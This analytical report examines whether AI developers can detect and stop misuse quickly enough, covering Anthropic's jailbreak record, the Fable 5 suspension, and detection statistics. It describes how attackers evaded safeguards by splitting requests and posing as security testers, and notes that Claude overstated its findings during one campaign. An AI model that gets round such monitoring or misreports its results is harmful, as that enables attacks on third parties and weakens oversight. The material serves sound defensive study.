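The forecast does not cover private jailbreaks. Anthropic thought an attacker who found one alone or bought one was unlikely to get lasting help from it, because bounty hunters and people who post jailbreaks online would probably soon find the same weakness. Again, the argument is that the attacker's method would stop working, not that Anthropic would notice the attacker.

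### What nine months of use added

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) compared the forecast with experience. The company had not learned of any publicly known universal jailbreak for these classifiers since May 2025, so by that measure the record was better than the forecast. The firms it had hired to search private spaces also found none, though Anthropic admitted that they might not have gained access to the right ones.

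The response had gone less well, because the jailbreaks that bounty hunters and outside red-teamers found took longer to fix than Anthropic had hoped. One still had no complete fix when the report came out. Bounty hunters sign a confidentiality agreement, so a jailbreak known only to them and Anthropic may not seem urgent. But these were the only real cases for checking the response time, and they were evidence against the earlier optimism.

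Anthropic had also given less priority to offline monitoring because it hadn't found the results "actionable enough". Offline monitoring was the measure in the 2025 report most likely to reveal someone using a private jailbreak. Without it, the safety argument about such a person relied on how hard jailbreaks are to find, how much they tend to degrade answers, and the chance that fixing a known jailbreak would also close an unknown one. By February, the argument depended more on prevention than it had nine months earlier. Anthropic still judged the overall risk very low but not negligible.

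The report's advice to the rest of the industry gave detection a larger role. It recommended that developers restrict what their models do "and/or" quickly detect and act on violations, and that they make a strong case that users can't reliably get around these measures. Under a literal reading, a developer could satisfy this recommendation with detection alone.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

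Biological weapons take months to make, so a fix within days could be soon enough. Cyberattacks can move much faster, but Anthropic applied a similar argument to them in June 2026. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced two versions of the same underlying model, both released on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and passed queries on some sensitive topics to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had some of the safeguards lifted and went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

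Three days later the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

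Anthropic replied the same day with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, which contains a plain detect-and-respond argument. The company conceded that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. It said it had tried to make such jailbreaks very expensive and relied on monitoring to "quickly detect and shut down any successful attacks". To support this monitoring, it had started requiring 30-day retention of customers' data.

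Shutting down an attack means stopping the attacker, so this claim is about people as well as vulnerabilities. But Anthropic gave no figure for "quickly" or for how long an attacker would need, so an outsider can't tell whether the timing condition holds. Anthropic also didn't say, in either of its two accounts, whether its monitoring had detected the Amazon researchers' work. It might have had no reason to, since it considered the behaviour borderline and unlikely to be dangerous.

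Most of Anthropic's defence concerned uplift instead. It tested several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could reproduce the demonstration, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the jailbreak gave its users nothing new, and it hardly matters how soon anyone would have caught them. Anthropic also argued that every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, so a precedent of recalling a model over one of them would halt almost all releases.

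The government's reasoning is harder to assess because, by Anthropic's account, the letter gave no specifics about the national security concern. There is a reasonable case for its caution, though. Fable 5's safeguards kept the general public from using the abilities of Mythos 5, and by the third day after release the government knew of a way past them. The first finding was minor, but the next one might not be. If a serious jailbreak could lead to an attack within hours, waiting for monitoring to find the attacker would be risky.

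The two sides therefore disagreed about how serious a vulnerability must be before a developer withdraws a model. Clymer and colleagues avoid the problem by giving their imaginary developer a numerical threshold. Anthropic had no such threshold for cyberattacks, and has since begun drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

### The terms of Fable 5's return

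On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. *Fable's Return and Fallout* quotes a letter in which Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said weeks of negotiation had produced "significant progress". The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, this came after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments.

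The most concrete change was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Government researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both versions were extremely strong. If so, the return depended at least as much on the commitments as on how good the new classifier was.

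Anthropic promised government partners earlier access to new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also set up a new bounty programme and announced a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. Apart from the notices about misuse, these measures help the developer and the government find and fix weaknesses in the safeguards. The monitoring team can start on a patch sooner, but it won't find an attacker whose jailbreak nobody has reported.

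The episode also gives a rough idea of response times. Anthropic cut off access almost immediately after the order arrived. The model came back with a patch 19 days later, well over the 1 to 10 days in the ASL-3 report, although much of that time may have been spent on negotiation and government testing. Suspending a model is evidently fast, but it is also very disruptive, since by Anthropic's count the model had reached hundreds of millions of people. A safety case that relies on suspension as a last resort needs evidence that the developer would use it. In this case the government forced the suspension, and Anthropic thought the finding didn't justify it.

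### Later changes to the argument

By the summer, Anthropic was relying more on stored conversations than it had in February. In April, it recorded that it had finished an internal study of how different data retention rules could improve its safeguards, and the 30-day rule followed in June. Many business customers don't want their data kept. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that by September the company was offering them protections it called equivalent to keeping no data, while still allowing it to police malicious use. In the version Pogorelec describes, the record goes to the customer's security team, so time to detection depends partly on how quickly that team reads it and whether the person misusing the model is on the team.

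Anthropic does stop individual people who misuse its models. Its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which it disrupted malicious activity, strengthened its safeguards and, where appropriate, passed information to the authorities. All the cases involved its less powerful models, and it found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. The stronger safeguards on those two models may have kept attackers away, or some attackers may have got through unnoticed, and we can't tell which from the number of cases alone.

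Anthropic also hasn't turned this work into a safety case for cyberattacks. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's next risk report, points out that offensive hacking has no chapter, risk rating or threshold there, even though it influenced the sections on monitoring and data retention. Anthropic's report came two months after the government suspended Fable 5 over its hacking abilities, but it still contained no structured argument that the company could catch a hacker in time.

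OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's plans also include monitoring. During the Fable dispute, however, OpenAI was asked to restrict access to GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) come closest to an argument about people, because they define monitoring to include the response. They describe a general approach, so a safety case for a particular model would still have to state how long detection and response take.

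Anthropic also disclosed in its August report a gap in its safeguards that did not involve jailbreaks. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. In the ASL-3 report, Anthropic had said that it expected classifier failures to be rare and would regard one as somewhat worse than a period with a universal jailbreak available.

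Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, and Anthropic presumably knows who they are, so the danger was probably lower than the number of conversations suggests. Still, the gap stayed open until April, even though the February report had described regular tests to confirm that the classifiers blocked the same content on each cloud platform. A bounty programme or monitoring of black markets is unlikely to find a gap like this, because nobody has to defeat a safeguard to use it, so the developer has to check that its classifiers are running on every route to the model.

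## How misuse is detected and what delays it

Even when its classifiers run on every route to the model, a developer can seldom tell from one message that a user means harm. It usually has to combine weak signs from many messages, which takes time. These are the usual steps:

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Delay it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring single messages | A request or an answer, sometimes with the conversation so far | A score, and perhaps a block | Almost none |
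| Rescoring stored conversations | Whole conversations | Flagged conversations | The wait for the next run |
| Combining evidence per account | Results from all of a user's conversations | Flagged accounts | The time the user takes to leave enough evidence |
| Linking accounts | Payment details, devices, internet addresses | Groups of accounts that probably belong together | The wait until the accounts have something in common |
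| Human investigation | Flagged accounts and their history | A judgement about what the user is doing | The queue, plus the time to read the history |
| Tips from outside | Reports from victims, researchers and other companies | A lead to check against the logs | However long the outsider takes to notice and report it |

A case may skip some of these steps. A tip can send an investigator straight to an account that no classifier has flagged.

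### Scoring single messages

A real-time classifier has to finish before the user gets an answer, so developers use fast models. The classifier may read the text or, as Bengio and colleagues note, the model's internal computations. A high score doesn't always lead to a block. Anthropic sometimes adds instructions that steer the model's answer, for example when a user seems to be producing spam. It also investigates patterns of violations within accounts.

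Many of the messages that matter are dual-use, meaning that both attackers and legitimate users send them. A security engineer testing her employer's network and a criminal breaking into it may ask for the same scan. Developers can still block such requests. For Fable 5, Anthropic set a wider "safety margin" than for its other models, so the classifiers also block some harmless and low-risk requests that resemble dangerous ones. A wider margin makes prevention more reliable, but it makes each blocked request weaker evidence against its sender.

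Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, studied how well a classifier can detect misuse from single messages. They took dangerous questions that leading models refuse and milder ones that the models answer, and rewrote both as jailbreaks or as sets of smaller, harmless-looking questions. They then tested whether Llama Guard 3, a small open classifier from Meta, could identify which prompts came from the dangerous questions.

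The classifier's AUC, the chance that it scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one, was 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on the smaller questions. Random guessing would get 0.5. After the classifier was trained on a fifth of the prompts, its AUC rose to 0.89 on jailbreaks and 0.76 on the smaller questions. Developers' own classifiers are probably better, but the smaller questions are difficult for them too, because many are harmless on their own.

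### Rescoring stored conversations

Offline classifiers run after the user has the answer, so the developer can use a larger model on the whole conversation without keeping the user waiting. Anthropic gave this as a reason why offline classifiers can outperform real-time ones. The delay depends on how often the developer runs them. A nightly run adds 12 hours on average for messages sent at random times.

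When a researcher reports a new jailbreak, a developer that has stored conversations can also search them for earlier uses and find the people who benefited. A patch alone would not identify those people.

Even a detector that reads a whole conversation may miss misuse if the user spreads a project over several conversations. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) ran detectors on 336 test cases, including simulated attacks in which the user assembled a phishing kit or the makings of a petrol bomb across separate sessions. When a detector judged each session by itself, 96.2 per cent of its flags were correct, but it found only 44.6 per cent of the attackers.

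### Combining evidence on one account

Isak and Dressman's own detector, Magnet, keeps a checklist for each user. Experts first break each kind of attack into components, which for phishing might include a fake login page, an email template and instructions for hosting the page. A language model then reads the assistant's answers from all of a user's sessions and permanently ticks off any components they contain. The developer flags the user once the ticks cover a large enough share of the components for any one attack. Magnet found 75 per cent of the attackers, and about 95 per cent of its flags were correct. The second figure comes from a balanced test set and would be much lower among real users, very few of whom are attackers.

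A checklist that only grows could also be unfair to honest long-term users, such as a security consultant who might eventually tick every box. Isak and Dressman added harmless sessions to attackers' histories and found that accuracy held up fairly well, but this doesn't show what happens to long-standing legitimate accounts. Magnet also finds only the kinds of attack that experts have already broken down.

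Brown and colleagues instead stored each user's most suspicious prompts, up to 30 from a history of 10 to 400, and asked a model to judge the user from those. The AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86 with the larger of two models, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the smaller one. Simulated attackers who mixed in many harmless requests could still raise the false-positive rate considerably.

These figures measure how well a detector sorts users, but a safety case must also show how soon it does so. Some delay is built into the method. If Magnet's cut-off is half the components of an attack, a user already has half of what they need by the time Magnet flags them.

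### Why fewer false alarms mean slower detection

One way to estimate this delay is to use sequential detection theory, a branch of statistics with roots in factory quality control. Its best-known test is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which E. S. Page proposed in 1954.

For each message, the developer works out how much more likely it is to come from someone misusing the model than from an ordinary user. The logarithm of that ratio is the message's score, x. A message three times as common among misusers scores about 1.1, and one half as common scores about −0.7. The developer adds up the scores for each account, resets the total to zero whenever it would go negative, and raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold h:

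S(n) = max(0, S(n − 1) + x(n)), with an alarm when S(n) ≥ h

Without the reset, years of harmless use would build up a large negative total, and someone who stole the account could misuse it extensively before the total climbed back to zero.

For an ordinary user, the likelihood ratio of a run of messages averages 1, however long the run. The chance that the total climbs from zero to h before its next reset is therefore at most 1 in e^h, so there are at least e^h messages per false alarm on average. For someone misusing the model, the total rises with each message by an average amount I, the information per message. Its unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms. This gives:

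Mean number of messages to a false alarm ≥ e^h

Delay in messages ≈ h / I

If a developer accepts one false alarm per million messages, it sets the threshold h to the natural logarithm of a million, about 13.8. If each message from a misuser adds 0.05 nats of evidence on average, the delay is 13.8 / 0.05, or about 276 messages. A misuser who needs only 50 messages accumulates an average of 2.5 nats and will usually finish long before the alarm.

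The developer could lower the threshold h, but this shortens the delay surprisingly little. Accepting one false alarm per thousand messages instead of one per million only halves the delay, from 276 messages to 138. To catch the 50-message user on time, h would have to be 2.5, which guarantees only 12 messages between false alarms. The guarantee is cautious, so a developer could do better by tuning h by simulation. If the scores follow a bell curve, tuning would reduce the delay for one false alarm per million messages to about 200 messages, which is still far too many.

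Adding up the same scores in a cleverer way wouldn't help much either. The mathematician Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that, when false alarms are rare, no test with the same false-alarm rate has a substantially shorter worst-case delay than this one. His proof assumes that messages are independent and that the developer knows how both kinds of user behave. Real messages aren't independent, so Magnet can gain from looking at combinations of them. An analyst learns more from seeing a login page and a password-reset email together than from their separate scores.

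The developer gains most from getting more information per message. Brown and colleagues' results suggest rough, realistic values if we assume that the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal spread. An AUC of 0.60 then corresponds to about 0.064 nats per message and a delay of about 215 messages. An AUC of 0.76, which the classifier reached after training on similar attacks, corresponds to about 0.5 nats per message and a delay of about 28 messages. That delay would be short enough to interrupt a 50-message project, provided the developer already had examples to train on.

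It would also require every message to belong to the project. If only one message in ten does, the delay rises from 28 messages to about 1,900. This can happen even when a user isn't hiding anything, since many people use one account for everything.

How long this takes depends on how fast the user sends messages. At ten a day, 276 messages take four weeks. An AI agent that sends one every ten seconds takes 46 minutes, but its attack may progress just as quickly.

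### Several accounts and several providers

A total for one account is of little use if the person spreads their messages across several. In the example, someone who divides 50 messages evenly among five accounts sends ten from each, which leaves an average of half a nat of evidence per account, far below the threshold. If the developer can link the accounts, it can add the evidence together.

Isak and Dressman suggest that payment methods, device fingerprints, login tokens and internet addresses could be used to link user IDs, but leave testing them to future work. Their 75 per cent figure assumes one user ID per attacker. Linking can also mistake many people for one. Thousands of students may share a university's internet address, and their combined chemistry questions would look like those of a single, very suspicious user.

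The opposite problem occurs when many people share an account. For example, a company that builds an app on a developer's model may send all its customers' requests through one account. OpenAI lets such companies attach an identifier to each user. With identifiers, if suspicious hacking activity passes a set threshold, OpenAI may cut off the individual user after human review and warnings. Without them, it may cut off the whole organisation.

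A developer can't see what a user does with a competitor's model or with one running on the user's own computer. In Brown and colleagues' threat model, the attacker asks the well-guarded model only harmless-looking questions, then uses a weaker, unguarded model to combine the answers. The most incriminating part therefore never appears in the developer's logs, however long it keeps them. Developers can partly make up for this by sharing what they find, but only after one of them has noticed something.

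### What investigators look for

An investigator has to decide whether a flagged account belongs to a criminal, a student or a professional tester, and which accounts to look at first. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) looked for signs that separate the most dangerous attackers from the rest. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts, and Guru and colleagues selected those with enough detail to classify.

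Each account's activity was compared with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, and each user received a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds up the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. It measures how concerning a case is rather than how likely an attack was to succeed.

Several signs that investigators traditionally rely on turned out to be weak indicators of risk. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the risk score, after Guru and colleagues removed skill from the score to avoid circularity. The number of techniques a person used had a correlation of 0.27. Each accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in risk. Whether people used the chat interface, the programming interface or a coding agent made no measurable difference, and 80 per cent of them had used Anthropic's agent, Claude Code.

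The tasks people asked the model to do were a better sign of risk. The strongest sign was lateral movement, which means moving from one compromised machine to others on the same network. Only 54 of the 832 users got the model's help with this, and their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Requests for help with stealing stored passwords and installing hidden web access to a server were also three to five times as common among the highest-risk users. Of all the users, 84 per cent sought help with avoiding detection and about two-thirds with writing malware, so these requests did little to distinguish the highest-risk users from the rest.

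The highest-scoring attacker, a suspected state espionage group, used 30 techniques, no more than some low-risk users did. The group stood out because it had connected an AI agent to hacking tools in a way that let the agent carry out many stages of an attack by itself. ATT&CK has no category for this. Anthropic has since expanded its classifiers to cover the high-risk techniques and is developing signals to detect this kind of autonomous operation.

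Lateral movement is a problem for a safety case because it comes late. By then, the attacker is already inside the victim's network, perhaps hours from stealing the data. A developer that waits for this sign will make fewer mistakes about whom to investigate, but many of its detections may come after the critical detection point. Earlier signs, such as requests for malware, leave more time but are much more common.

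The study's sample is also limited to accounts that Anthropic had caught and banned. It can help rank known attackers, but it doesn't show how to tell them from legitimate security testers, who also practise lateral movement, or what the attackers Anthropic missed were doing. The share of users with at least medium risk rose from about a third in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise.

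Investigation adds further delay, because someone has to get to the alert and then read what may be weeks of conversations. Anthropic aims to have a system by 1 January 2027 that can investigate with little or no human involvement, starting with possible cyberattacks on some of its products. This could greatly shorten the delay, but the developer would need evidence that the system's verdicts are as good as a human investigator's.

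### Tips from outside

Some leads don't depend on classifiers. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists intelligence partners and public sources alongside the company's own detection tools and enforcement team. The firms that Anthropic pays to search criminal forums also look for stolen keys, the codes that let software use a customer's account. According to Anthropic, they look especially for keys from organisations whose staff have exemptions from the biological and chemical weapons classifiers. A thief with such a key might never trigger a block.

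Outside tips are especially valuable against attackers who have learned to avoid the developer's own detectors, but a victim usually reports an attack after the damage has begun. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case in which an attacker used a stolen customer key for about three weeks. The developer may be unable to trace even an early tip to an account if it has already deleted the relevant conversations.

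### When the developer keeps no data

Many business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the developer doesn't keep their requests or the model's answers. Real-time classifiers still work, but the developer can't rescore or read the conversations later. OpenAI partly compensates by putting extra safeguards on individual requests from these customers.

Anthropic's 30-day rule ended this arrangement for its most capable models on every cloud platform. The company expected the rule to be unpopular, but its August risk report called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who rewords the same request hundreds of times, hoping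 to get one version past the safeguards. Employees can't read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in limited circumstances, such as when an automated system flags something, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing checks for customers with zero data retention judge each interaction separately. Its new system, Private Safety Processing, looks for patterns across interactions while the content stays in storage the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI's staff learn only the type and severity of a problem. The system doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT accounts, but zero retention never applied to those, as The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*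 notes.

Anthropic announced a similar system on 1 September. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* promised eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the system was ready. Pogorelec reports that the public beta came in late November. For almost three months, then, Anthropic presumably checked some customers' requests only one at a time, on models for which it had called retention essential. These customers were established companies rather than anonymous users, but Anthropic's announcement warns about thieves using such companies' credentials.

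Under both systems, software can detect a pattern in data that the developer's investigators can't read. If an attacker uses API keys stolen from two banks, each bank's security team may see only part of the activity, and someone has to persuade both banks to share what they have. OpenAI's customers can choose to share relevant information, but asking for it takes time.

Detection across requests may not require stored conversations. A developer could delete the text and keep only a CUSUM total, which is one number per account, or a Magnet checklist, which is a row of ticks. According to Isak and Dressman, a number may not be enough because the significance of a harmless-looking fragment can depend on what the user obtains weeks later. By then, with the text deleted, nobody can correct the fragment's original score. A checklist partly solves this problem, but only for attacks that experts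 have listed. Without the text, the developer also can't apply a better classifier to old conversations, and an investigator who receives an alert has nothing to read.

A 30-day limit causes a milder version of the same problem. In the CUSUM example, a user who sends five relevant messages a day takes about eight weeks to reach the threshold of 13.8. By then, unless Anthropic had already flagged the earlier messages, the investigator would find only the last 150 of the 276 messages.

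## How long attackers operate before they are stopped

The delays estimated so far come from formulas and laboratory tests, and real attackers may be easier or harder to catch. AI developers have published little about how long they take to find an attacker, but security companies have been timing attacks on computer networks for years.

### When each clock starts and stops

Security teams mostly use four measures:

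| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|
| Dwell time | The attacker first gets into the network | The victim learns of the intrusion, from its own staff or from anyone else |
| Mean time to detect | The attack begins, or first leaves a trace | The security team recognises the attack |
| Mean time to respond | The security team recognises the attack | Staff begin to act, or finish containing the attack |
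| Breakout time | The attacker gets into a first machine | The attacker moves from there to a second machine |

Dwell time and mean time to detect both correspond to D, the time to detection. Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to spread to other machines. An intruder who has spread is harder to remove, so defenders treat breakout as a deadline, much like H, the time to irreversible harm.

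Mean time to respond is the vaguest of the four, because teams disagree about which event ends the response. In a recent attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a non-profit run by volunteers, counting to containment rather than to the first response adds nine hours. On 21 September 2026, attackers used two previously unknown vulnerabilities to take over the institute's ticketing system, and AI agents carried out the rest of the attack. The institute said it detected the attack in 19 minutes, according to *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026). It took 19 hours to mount a first response and another nine to contain the attack.

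The institute could therefore report a response time of 19 hours or 28. The timing condition depends on the longer figure, because the attackers could do damage until the volunteers had contained them. Detection took about 1 per cent of the total, so even instant detection would have shortened it very little. The volunteers had to assemble in person, so a company with a night shift would presumably have been faster.

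### Dwell times in Mandiant's investigations

The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers targeted attacks that Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigated for the affected organisations in 2025. The median dwell time, which is how long an intruder is present before being detected, was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who get remote jobs under false identities to earn money for their government. These workers are hard for an employer to spot because they use logins it issued.

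The rise from 11 to 14 days may reflect a change in the mix of attackers rather than slower defenders. Espionage groups made up 16 per cent of the groups Mandiant observed in 2025, up from 8 per cent, while the share of financially motivated groups fell from 55 to 41 per cent. A larger share of slow cases can raise the median even if each kind of attack takes as long to find as before. Mandiant attributes most of the change to this mix, though *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) also mentions attackers' growing skill at evading defences. A change in mix could also shift an AI developer's median. If the developer banned thousands of clumsy spammers in their first hour, its median would fall even if it caught spies no sooner.

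Victims found the first evidence of an intrusion themselves in 52 per cent of cases, up from 43 per cent. An outside party told them in 34 per cent, and the attacker told them in the remaining 14 per cent. In ransomware cases, where criminals lock an organisation's files and demand payment, victims first heard from the attacker 44 per cent of the time and noticed the intrusion themselves 41 per cent of the time.

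Dwell time ends when the victim learns of the attack, whether from an alert or from a ransom note. If criminals lock a hospital's files three days after breaking in and leave a note, the hospital's dwell time is three days. That looks good compared with a median of 14 days, but the hospital's defenders prevented nothing. A developer that reports its time to detection should therefore separate the cases it found before the harm from those it learned about because of the harm.

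At the other extreme, intrusions using BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average. BRICKSTORM is a hidden means of access that attackers install on network equipment that can't run ordinary security software. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, and Mandiant warns that this leaves them unable to work out how the attacker got in. Some attackers also delete logs or disguise when they changed a file. If the earliest evidence is gone, the dwell time an investigator calculates may be only a minimum.

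### Attacks that take minutes

Some groups specialise in breaking in and leave the extortion to others. The median time between the break-in and the hand-off to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant explains that the first group used to sell its access on underground markets, but now often works with a partner and installs the partner's tools during the break-in.

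The partner can still return at any time, so the time from break-in to ransomware may be longer than 22 seconds. But defenders have lost the period, most of a working day, when the intruder probably only wanted to sell the access. Mandiant therefore advises them to treat alerts about minor infections as urgent.

Breakout times have fallen too. CrowdStrike (2026), the security company that introduced the measure, puts the average for criminal groups in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest case at 27 seconds. The average was 48 minutes in 2024, and 1 hour 58 minutes in the company's 2018 report. CrowdStrike used to recommend detecting an intrusion within one minute, investigating it within ten and removing the attacker within 60. A team that took the full 60 minutes would now remove the attacker about half an hour after the average criminal group had spread to a second machine.

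Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's tracking of attackers, told Columbus that the rule is "kind of dead". The company is also moving away from breakout time, because AI agents get from the first machine to the next so quickly, but its executives haven't agreed on a replacement.

Theft can be nearly as quick. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, found that the fastest attackers it investigated went from first access to stealing data in 72 minutes. CrowdStrike's August threat-hunting report (2026) describes a group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. Amazon's head of security said that in July an AI agent completed a full attack on one of the company's decoy servers in 12 minutes 42 seconds. These are the fastest or most striking cases, so they indicate how short H can be, not its typical value.

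Still, these times are far shorter than the usual dwell time. Suppose detection times follow the exponential curve used earlier, with a median of 14 days, and the response is instant. Defenders would then stop about one in 400 of the attackers who need 72 minutes. To stop 95 per cent of them, the median detection time would have to be about 17 minutes. Fast attacks are easier to detect than slow ones, so real defenders would stop more than one in 400, but they would have to stop several hundred times that share for a detect-and-respond argument to work.

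Some of these attackers use AI systems that a developer could in principle monitor. CrowdStrike traced four attackers between May and August 2026, all of whom used Anthropic's Claude Code. One of them broke into at least 15 Argentine healthcare organisations. In one organisation's network, the defences blocked the agent's first attempt, and it switched to another method 29 seconds later. Within another 17 minutes, it had copied five scrambled passwords from the server that controls the network's accounts.

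CrowdStrike could see the agents at work because all four attackers left their tools in openly accessible web directories. Anthropic didn't reply to Columbus before publication, so it isn't publicly known whether its monitoring had already detected any of the four.

### What Anthropic has disclosed about its own cases

Anthropic has described other attackers whom it did find. The cases below come from its *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025), its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), and the September 2026 report that included the stolen-key case mentioned earlier.

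| Case | Start | Detection | Stop | Harm already done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion with Claude Code | Not disclosed | June 2025 | Anthropic banned the accounts; date not disclosed | At least 17 organisations potentially affected in one month |
| Espionage against Vietnam | Not disclosed; the campaign lasted nine months | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Telecoms companies and government databases apparently breached |
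| GTG-1002 espionage campaign | Not disclosed | Mid-September 2025 | Anthropic banned accounts over the next ten days | About 30 organisations targeted, a handful breached |
| Attacks using a stolen API key | Not disclosed; the attacker used the key for about three weeks | Not disclosed | Anthropic banned the accounts; date not disclosed | A French retail chain breached, among others |
| Breach of a business software company | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | As above | Bulk data theft within hours of first access |
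| Hacktivist using stolen keys | Spring 2026; the campaign lasted a month | Not disclosed | Date not disclosed | At least 14 organisations breached |
| Dating-app network | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Anthropic banned the accounts; date not disclosed | At least 25,000 people reached in two weeks |

No row has dates for both the first misuse and its detection, so nobody outside Anthropic can calculate D for any of these cases. Some details still help show how detection and harm relate.

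The extortionist had Claude Code scan for vulnerable networks, steal data and write ransom demands of $75,000 to $500,000. The attacker reached 17 organisations in a month, or about one every two days, so stopping the operation a week earlier might have spared four. The June detection date comes from the November report. In August, Anthropic had written only that the 17 organisations were attacked in "the last month", without saying which month.

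Anthropic apparently found this attacker through ad hoc threat hunting, in which investigators look for misuse without an alert to start from. It describes the Vietnam case as found that way, "like with the first case", and the first case in the report is the extortion case. Afterwards, Anthropic began building a classifier for this kind of activity and a second method to make sure its standard monitoring would catch it, which suggests that the standard monitoring had missed this attacker. How quickly investigators find an attacker by hunting depends on where they happen to look, so a safety case can't assume that they will find the next one as quickly.

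### Ten days to map one campaign

Anthropic believes that the Chinese state sponsors the group it calls GTG-1002. The group's operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They gave agents small tasks that each looked legitimate, and Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work. Anthropic writes that the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained, but that the deception had worked long enough for the group to launch its campaign.

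At its peak, GTG-1002 sent several requests a second. In the CUSUM example, a misuser reached the alarm threshold after about 276 messages, which would take just over two minutes at two messages a second. If GTG-1002 lasted much longer than that, each message probably provided very little evidence of misuse, or else Anthropic's systems weren't adding up the evidence across tasks and accounts. Anthropic doesn't say how long detection took, but it mentions sessions that continued over multiple days, so the campaign lasted at least that long.

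Anthropic's response took ten days, during which it worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations where appropriate and coordinated with the authorities. An investigation like this can find accounts that one quick ban would have missed. But some of the group's attacks took only hours. In one example, Claude took one to four hours to find a vulnerability, exploit it and explore the system behind it, with two to ten minutes of human attention. In another, Claude took two to six hours to copy a database and sort its contents, with five to twenty minutes of human attention.

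Together, those two sequences take between 3 and 10 hours. An account that stayed open until the tenth day would have had time to run both in succession at least two dozen times. Anthropic doesn't disclose how much the group did between the first detection and the last ban, which readers would need to know to judge the response.

Claude's errors also slowed the group down. It often exaggerated its findings, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. This lengthened H in 2025, but a developer shouldn't count on the same delay with later models.

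### Theft in hours and deception over weeks

In 2026, Anthropic banned several people it suspected of belonging to ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. One breach took only hours from first access to bulk theft. In another, the attacker started with one stolen developer token, a credential that software uses to log in, and had full control of the victim's cloud systems about three hours later. A third attacker collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

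The stolen API key belonged to one of the group's victims, whose legitimate traffic gave the attackers some cover. At this speed, three weeks of use was enough time for many breaches. If Anthropic had found the key on the second day, it would probably have been too late to protect the first company attacked but in time to protect most of the others.

The hacktivist in the table spent a month rotating between several stolen keys, which spread the activity across the key owners' accounts. This one person broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, mainly political parties, media organisations and their suppliers, and built a searchable dark-web site from the stolen records. Blocking the keys after that would not have recovered the records.

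The dating apps caused harm more gradually. A Chinese studio ran over 20 apps that charged users for extra messages. The studio advertised everyone users could meet as human, but Claude played most of them. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 invented people and about 2.36 million messages, or roughly 170,000 a day.

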